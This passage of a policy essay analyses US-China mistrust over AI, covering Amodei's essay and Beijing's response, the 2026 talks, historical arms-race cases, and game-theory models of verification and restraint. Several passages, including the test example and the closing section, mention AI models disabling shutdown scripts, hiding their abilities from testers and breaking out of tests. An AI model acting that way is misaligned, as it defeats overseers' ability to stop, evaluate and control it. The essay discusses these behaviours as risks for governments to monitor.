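Beijing responded within two days. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" "packed with containment provisions", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that he also called for "open and inclusive" development. The Commerce Ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United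 States wanted "technological hegemony".

Amodei's demands are consistent given his beliefs. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but estimates of the American lead ran from three to eighteen months. Unless China also slowed down, American companies could take that much time only if their lead grew. On this reasoning, chip controls are a safety measure because they extend the lead and give the companies more time for precautions. He also believed that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Shultz objected that American companies' own precautions were poor and that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about those risks.

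A Chinese official could explain the call for chip controls more simply as an attempt to hold China back, since someone who wanted only that would have asked for the same controls. The slowdown offered China nothing, because American companies would slow only as far as they could while staying ahead. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators did involve some sacrifice, but it was meant to reassure Americans, and Chinese officials had no way to check it.

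Amodei's company also stood to gain, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing some of its market to cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that an AI company gains influence and a higher valuation when people regard it as "strategic infrastructure". Liu also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

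Chinese readers had also seen the argument before. In May, Anthropic published a paper arguing that democracies "must lead" in AI. Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company was advising Washington to slow China down instead of encouraging dialogue.

The Commerce Ministry's response is a good example of the mistake Jervis described, overestimating a rival's unity. As Stan noted, the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. On September 13 Trump dismissed the slowdown that Amodei wanted. But American hostility was real. The chip controls were government policy, and a few days earlier three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's model.

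The evidence suggests that Amodei was sincere about the danger. In July, at least several weeks before the essay, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Even some of his critics find him too sincere. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's views on China to religious dogma, which implies that the company believes them and isn't just using them as a sales pitch.

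Some Western readers reached the opposite conclusion to Beijing's. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Leavy and the Global Times each objected to the half of the plan that would hurt their own side.

Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that Chinese analysts have trouble believing how deeply some Americans hold these convictions. The analysts read the same posts and papers as American experts, but they look for the real motive in balance sheets and polls and expect to find a coordinated plan. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he prefers democracy. The man, who had worked around AI for years, was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

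Chinese engineers once thought they shared a global project with their American counterparts, but Zhang found that some were now furious. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on September 13 that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on if he stopped. He also wrote that Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Amodei makes much the same argument about the Communist Party. Each believes the other side's AI would be worse, which can be reason enough to race. Liu does not make Chinese policy, but state-owned media covered his post sympathetically.

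Amodei's plan could also create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes an earlier essay of his for ignoring this. Bauschard (2026) worries in *The Race to What?* that a very large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Chinese leaders might then act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. If so, a wider lead would not necessarily provide the time Amodei wants for safety research.

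Beijing's reply did not change Amodei's mind. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society had asked in September what cooperation would look like on those terms. The essay's opening welcomes the new channel for AI incidents but does not answer Lee's question.

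### How Washington hears Chinese appeals

American officials have similar reasons to doubt China. In July 2026 Xi called for stronger global governance of AI, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that some in Washington interpreted WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI.

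The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reported that it ranked above most American models and that anyone could download it. Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had reached the frontier by copying, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. An American official could easily conclude that China was talking about safety to gain influence or to give its companies time to catch up.

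The suspicion that China wants influence is well founded, since an organization based in Shanghai gives it a larger say in the rules. But a government that feared AI would also want a say in them. The suspicion that China is trying to gain time is weaker, because a government that was behind and wanted time would ask the country ahead to slow down, and Xi did not. Chinese officials do ask for an end to restrictions on chips, which would help Chinese companies catch up whether or not anyone slowed down.

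A Global Times editorial on Amodei argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). An American official can discount this warning, as a Chinese official discounts Amodei's, because the speaker would benefit from being believed.

Kimi K3 made the problem worse. Xiaomeng Lu suggested that Chinese officials have more to fear now that their models are near the frontier. If so, their warnings are more likely to be sincere. But the same progress narrows the American lead and makes Washington more suspicious, so American trust in China could fall just as China's fear becomes real.

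Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, described both trends on September 3, nine days before Amodei's essay. Xiao saw the two countries converging in their concern about safety. Company leaders in both were discussing AGI and its risks more openly, Trump had issued his directives on AI security in June, and Xi had made safety one of the four themes of his July speech. In Xiao's account, a Chinese open model had also helped contain the Hugging Face breach.

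Trust had declined over the same months. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the model. Xiao criticized Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from the talks.

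Xiao presents stronger evidence of mistrust than of converging concern, because sanctions threats and import restrictions have consequences, while most of the signs of concern are speeches. The June directives went further than speeches, but they dealt mainly with hacking and the government's own use of AI, so we can infer little from them about whether the two governments fear the same catastrophe.

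Ten days later, Xiao told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect his company's advantage. That may be partly true. But if a scholar who had just argued for cooperation saw a commercial motive in an American warning, less sympathetic listeners in Beijing probably believed the motive was almost entirely commercial.

### Three earlier cases

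Historians can now compare what governments believed about some earlier rivals with what those rivals were doing.

| Case | What officials believed | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | In 1942, American officials feared Germany might be ahead | Germany's army had given up on a wartime bomb that year |
| Missile gap | In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962 | It had about four ready to launch in 1961 |
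| Soviet biological weapons | Many Soviet officials believed the United States had kept a secret program after 1969 | The American program had ended, while the Soviet one grew |

The Manhattan Project began partly because refugee physicists feared a German bomb. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the two countries might be in a race, but that he had no indication of how far Germany had got. In late 1944, American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. German physicists had made the opposite mistake. They thought they were ahead, so when their British captors told them about Hiroshima, several refused at first to believe it.

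This case shows that officials who know nothing about a rival may assume the worst, and that a program can continue after the fear that started it has gone. But it is a poor example of misjudged fear, because the Americans were wrong about what Germany could build rather than about how much danger Germany saw in building it. They were also at war with Hitler, and would hardly have relied on German restraint however well they understood it.

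The missile gap came closer to a spiral. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American estimates of its future missile force rose quickly. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev hoped to look strong without paying for the missiles, and he made the American overestimates worse by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

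By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the American estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, still several times the true number. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, because the buildup by then had military plans and political supporters of its own. The same could happen with AI, where chip plants and data centers will still exist if the fears that helped justify them turn out to be wrong. However, satellites can't show how likely Xi thinks a catastrophe is the way they could show the number of launchers.

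Biological weapons are the best example of a costly signal that failed. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive program, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Both superpowers then signed the 1972 convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991.

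Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was a weaker signal than it looked. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones, so giving them up sacrificed little. The historian Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had also fed Moscow false hints of a secret program. If so, part of the American government was undermining the reassurance Nixon had offered.

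But this case should also most worry anyone who wants more trust, because the Soviet Union was cheating on a ban that the United States kept. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Washington suspected a violation, but learned the scale of the program only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Mistaken beliefs about the Americans may have helped Soviet officials justify the program, but nobody has shown that knowing the truth would have stopped them.

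### Error or conflict of interest

Washington and Beijing may understand each other well enough and simply want incompatible things. Kydd himself concluded that American mistrust of the Soviet Union was probably justified during most of the Cold War. Lee thinks each country wants to prevent the other from controlling a technology it depends on. That conflict would remain even if each knew exactly how much the other feared AI.

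Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, argues that Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does. But Chinese models are still behind and do not seem close to improving themselves without human direction, so Chinese leaders regard runaway AI as an American problem and think the Americans are free to slow down. If Rapley is right, better knowledge of American fear would not persuade Beijing to slow down. Beijing might understand that fear correctly and still underestimate the danger to China, because an AI that escaped from an American company could do harm there.

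The two explanations are also connected, because conflicting interests make the warnings hard to believe. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rivals cannot resolve their disagreements just by telling each other the truth, because each has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. If the United States did not gain from a Chinese slowdown, Chinese officials could take American warnings at face value.

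The conflict alone probably explains what the two governments did in September 2026. Trump had rejected a slowdown before the Foreign Ministry replied to Amodei, and there is no sign that China was considering one. If Trump meant what he said about the danger, he would have raced even if he had understood Xi perfectly. Beijing's suspicions also did not prevent the summit or the agreement on a channel for AI incidents. Misjudged fear would matter much more if both governments became frightened enough to prefer mutual restraint, because by then each would have spent years treating the other's warnings as tactics.

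## Whether shared evidence, talks and verification can restore restraint

The usual remedies for a race change different parts of the earlier games. Shared tests and incident reports can change c, the loss a government expects from catastrophe. Talks can change how frightened each government thinks the other is. Verification can help without changing either belief, because it reduces how much a government must trust its rival before it can safely hold back.

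### Evidence about the danger

In the earlier example, a fearful government with a c of 30 and a bolder one with a c of 10 both race when G, the gain from racing alone, is 16. Their values of c might differ only because the fearful government puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the bolder one puts it at 3.3%.

Engineers from both countries test whether advanced models will disable the scripts meant to shut them down. Both governments consider the result three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The bolder government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to about 9% and its c rises to 28, so it would now hold back if it trusted its rival. The other government's estimate rises to 25%. They still disagree about the risk, but a mutual pause requires only that both have a c above 16.

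A reassuring result would have the opposite effect. If such a result were a third as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, the fearful government's c would fall to about 11, and that government would race whatever its rival did. Racing is reasonable if the danger is smaller than the government feared, but advocates of restraint therefore cannot assume that more evidence will help them.

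Both governments also have to accept the result, which is a good reason to run the tests together. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions of how to evaluate AI and test its safety. Xiao's center at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. Agreeing on terms is slow but useful, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Xiao found that many experts on both sides had similar concerns, including about loss of control, though their governments may not share them.

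Xiao worries that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake another country's malfunction for a deliberate attack. A prompt incident report explaining the malfunction could prevent retaliation, even if neither government changed its mind about when AI becomes catastrophic.

### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing tried an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Xiao and colleagues write that when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments.

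Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York a few days before the September summit. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

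Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the leaders' written commitments on AI in three sentences. The governments would establish an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet lists the same commitments and an agreement by both sides to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese list still calls it AI.

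Neither text specifies which incidents would count or what a government would have to disclose. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) described the channel as an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. The two economic officials can pass on a warning quickly, but they would need engineers to tell them whether a model had escaped or been stolen.

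Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" rather than "joint", and there seems to be no published text to confirm either wording. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account presents this as his request, not a joint commitment. The Chinese foreign ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules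 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he narrowed this to "major military actions". Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

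None of these commitments requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. A government determined to win the race could sign them all, so a signature is very weak evidence of restraint. For example, if frightened leaders would sign 95% of the time and bold leaders 90%, a signature should raise a rival's estimate of the probability that a government's leaders are frightened from 30% to only 31%.

Other statements and actions by American leaders would probably outweigh that one point. On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, Roytburg reported. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. When Bessent announced the military agreement, he also said that American laboratories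 had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

The incident channel could provide better evidence once the governments start using it. A government that reports a failure in one of its own laboratories reveals a weakness and invites criticism. If a frightened government would report a serious failure 60% of the time and a bold one only 20%, a single report would raise a rival's estimate of the probability that the reporting government was frightened from 30% to 56%. If frightened governments could be relied on to hold back, that would be just above the 53% needed for restraint when c is 30. Silence is harder to interpret, because it could mean nothing had gone wrong.

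Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control.

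A public agreement could create common knowledge in a way that a private phone line cannot. If Trump and Xi signed the same text in front of each other, neither would have to wonder whether the other had received the message. But they would have common knowledge only of what the text said, and both can already endorse "human control" while racing. The independent checks matter more, but they are also the hardest part to reconcile with Trump's opposition to "globalist" control of AI. Burnham has conceded little so far, since he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in December.

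### When rivals learn how close they are

Officials who want to build trust often propose that countries reveal how capable their AI is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), later published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, shows when this makes a race safer or more dangerous.

Their model extends one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a competitor's performance is its capability minus its safety level and the better performer always wins. In the extended model, the better performer is only more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves its odds.

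If the states are so hostile that each considers the other's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and each knows the other's capability, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Gap in capability | A lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time | A lead of 0.1 wins 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 59% |
| 1 | 15% | 14% |

If states discover that one is far ahead in the race, the leader can take full precautions and will probably still win. The laggard still cuts precautions, but it will probably lose. States that discover they are level cut precautions to get ahead, and they cut far more if a small lead is nearly enough to win.

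Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which states know each other's capabilities with one in which each state knows only its own and has to prepare for a range of possible rivals. Openness made the race safer overall, except when the race was highly decisive. In that case, openness did more harm when rivals were closely matched than it did good when they were far apart.

Evidence that a rival is failing can remove a reason to race. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Shared evidence might reassure the United States and China less, because the American lead may be only a few months. If a lead that short would decide who dominates the century, proving to both governments how small it is could make them more reckless. If AI's benefits spread gradually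 and the country that is behind still gets most of them, sharing that evidence would probably do more good than harm.

This result is about knowledge of capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states already know how bad a disaster would be, so neither can learn anything about the other's fear. Learning that a rival is frightened has a different effect, because a frightened government has more reason to trust a rival that shares its fear. Talks should therefore focus more on what each government fears and what would make it stop than on who has the best model.

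In practice, it is hard for a government to show that it takes the danger seriously without also revealing what its models can do. A report that a model had broken out of its test environment would suggest that the government was concerned, but it would also show rivals how good the model was at breaking out.

### Checking instead of trusting

In the earlier game, a government should hold back if its trust in its rival, p, exceeds G/c. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a breach immediately, in which case the other government starts racing too. This protects the government that was holding back and takes away the cheat's advantage. Holding back is then better when

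p > (1 − d)G/c

With G at 16, the trust required is:

| Chance of catching a breach | Fearful government (c = 30) | Bold government (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | No level of trust is enough |
| 50% | 27% | 80% |
| 75% | 13% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 16% |

The stronger argument for verification is that it can make racing less attractive to a bold government, which races because it expects to gain by racing alone. If the government would probably be caught, it cannot expect to race alone for long, so it may prefer a mutual pause even if it is no more afraid of AI than before. Shared evidence would have to convince it that AI is more dangerous than it thought, and talks would have to rely on its goodwill.

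The formula assumes that inspectors catch the cheat before it gains a useful lead. If they needed six months and the American lead was also six months, a high d would be much less reassuring.

Most verification proposals focus on chips, because training an advanced model takes very large numbers of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, ask the developer to account for the stored fingerprints, and rerun short parts of the training to check the records.

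Inspectors could look for a secret project by checking a random sample of a country's chips instead of every one. If the project used 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling works only if inspectors know about all the chips, so they would also have to track them from the factory. Tracking is becoming harder as China builds its own chip industry. A secret project would also need fewer chips each year as training methods improved.

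In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests less intrusive methods, such as tracking computing power and measuring a data center's electricity use. These could reveal that a large project existed, but not whether its developers were taking precautions.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Inspectors could count missiles without learning much else, but the same AI model may serve a bank and an army, and checking it would expose commercial and military secrets. They call this combination of shared use and exposed secrets a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and use watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of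 markets.

Such markings could help verify the agreement Bessent described in Shenzhen, because inspectors would at least know which systems it covered. The markings would do little to reduce the risk of loss of control, which could begin just as easily in a civilian laboratory.

Inspection can also start with an agreement narrower than a pause. According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council on September 23 that countries should first make small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to create biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. This order would let governments learn to inspect each other before anything as valuable as the lead in AI depended on it.

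### If both governments decide that AGI is near

Two governments' agreement that AGI is dangerous can make a race worse. The evidence that persuades them of the danger may also persuade them that AGI is powerful, and that belief raises G.

Suppose both governments expect gradual change, as in the earlier example where second place was worth 80 and first place 100. With G at 4 and c at 10, each needs to be 40% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. New evidence then convinces both that AGI is close and that the winner will take everything. Their c triples to 30, but G rises to 20 because second place is now worth nothing. Each government is three times as frightened, yet it now has to be 67% sure of its rival's restraint instead of 40%. Evidence of danger is therefore more useful for restraint when it does not also increase the perceived advantage of winning.

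A government that expects to lose such a race might also attack its rival's data centers before AGI arrives. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND volume, argues that what matters is what leaders believe AGI will do, not what it can actually do. In the same volume, Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks this fear is mistaken because a country could never properly test an AI-guided strike on every enemy missile, and the enemy could use decoys or move its weapons. But if Mueller is right, Fearon's argument would not prevent a war unless the leaders in both capitals believed it.

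Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. Protecting facilities can conflict with verification. A government that hides or disperses its data centers makes them harder to bomb but also harder to inspect, and its rival may wonder what they are for.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that each great power should be ready to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so that fear of sabotage restrains them all. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction". Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, rejects this plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither of two rivals could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's country without nuclear weapons, and neither would have an obvious threshold for when to try.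 Each would watch the other's progress with something close to paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities. He also wants the United States to watch foreign AI more closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, he wants it to make its society harder to damage by improving cybersecurity, disaster recovery and infrastructure protection. A country that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate would have less reason to strike first.

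Mazarr's plan is more convincing as a way to avoid war than as a way to avoid a race. His "restraint" means leaving the rival's projects alone, which both countries could do while developing AI as fast as they liked. The plan also depends on AI improving through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment gives either side absolute power. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, leaders might stop believing that they had time to recover. Resilience would limit the damage from many kinds of misuse, but it might not be enough against an AI that its developers could no longer stop.

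Unlike people who fear speed, Kreps argues that faster AI development could be safer if rivals could observe it. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what capabilities their rivals have or how those rivals would respond to pressure. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate. Similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962. Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders predict how others would interpret their actions, perhaps through simulations that several countries run with shared protocols.

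Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause a race or a war that nobody wants, but faster progress does not by itself reduce uncertainty. Most of the benefit depends on her assumption that governments can see each other's test results, computing power and similar signs of progress. In 2026 progress was very fast, yet outsiders could not see much of the best evidence about it. Openness is also riskier in a close race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found. And if AGI arrives sooner, developers have less time to learn to control it, which may matter more than shortening the period of diplomatic confusion.

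### Which danger to start with

In June, Xiao Qian singled out cyberattacks and biological weapons as the AI risks that most deserved the two governments' attention. Xiao also listed loss of control among the subjects that Chinese and American experts already discuss. Misuse is an easier place to start than loss of control because neither government wants a small group to make a pathogen, the agencies that would have to cooperate already exist, and nobody would have to slow AI development.

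Biology is a more promising subject for talks than cybersecurity. Washington and Beijing can treat a terrorist with a pathogen as a common enemy, but each suspects the other of hacking. Bessent complained that people were using Chinese models in cyberattacks. An American proposal to restrict open models would also threaten a technology that Chinese leaders value. Roytburg reported that Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organization that China launched in July, warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

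Governments can easily cooperate on preventing misuse, but this is no evidence that they would hold back from racing, because a government that intends to race also has every reason to help stop bioterrorists. Successful cooperation could even make racing more attractive, since better defenses against misuse reduce c.

Starting talks with loss of control would be a better test of intentions, because serious precautions could require developers to delay a model or let inspectors in. Such talks would also be more likely to fail, because the two governments have not agreed on a warning sign or said what they would do if they saw one. They could spend years negotiating the meaning of "human control" while their companies kept developing AI.

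But some work on loss of control would not require either country to slow down. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, thinks the two countries are unlikely to be open with each other soon about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems, but he lists loss of control among the civilian risks they could assess together. They could agree, for example, that the new channel covers any model that disables its shutdown script, hides its abilities from testers, or breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July. China's safety framework already lists all three as dangers. Some of these incidents would become public anyway, so each government could check whether the other had reported them.
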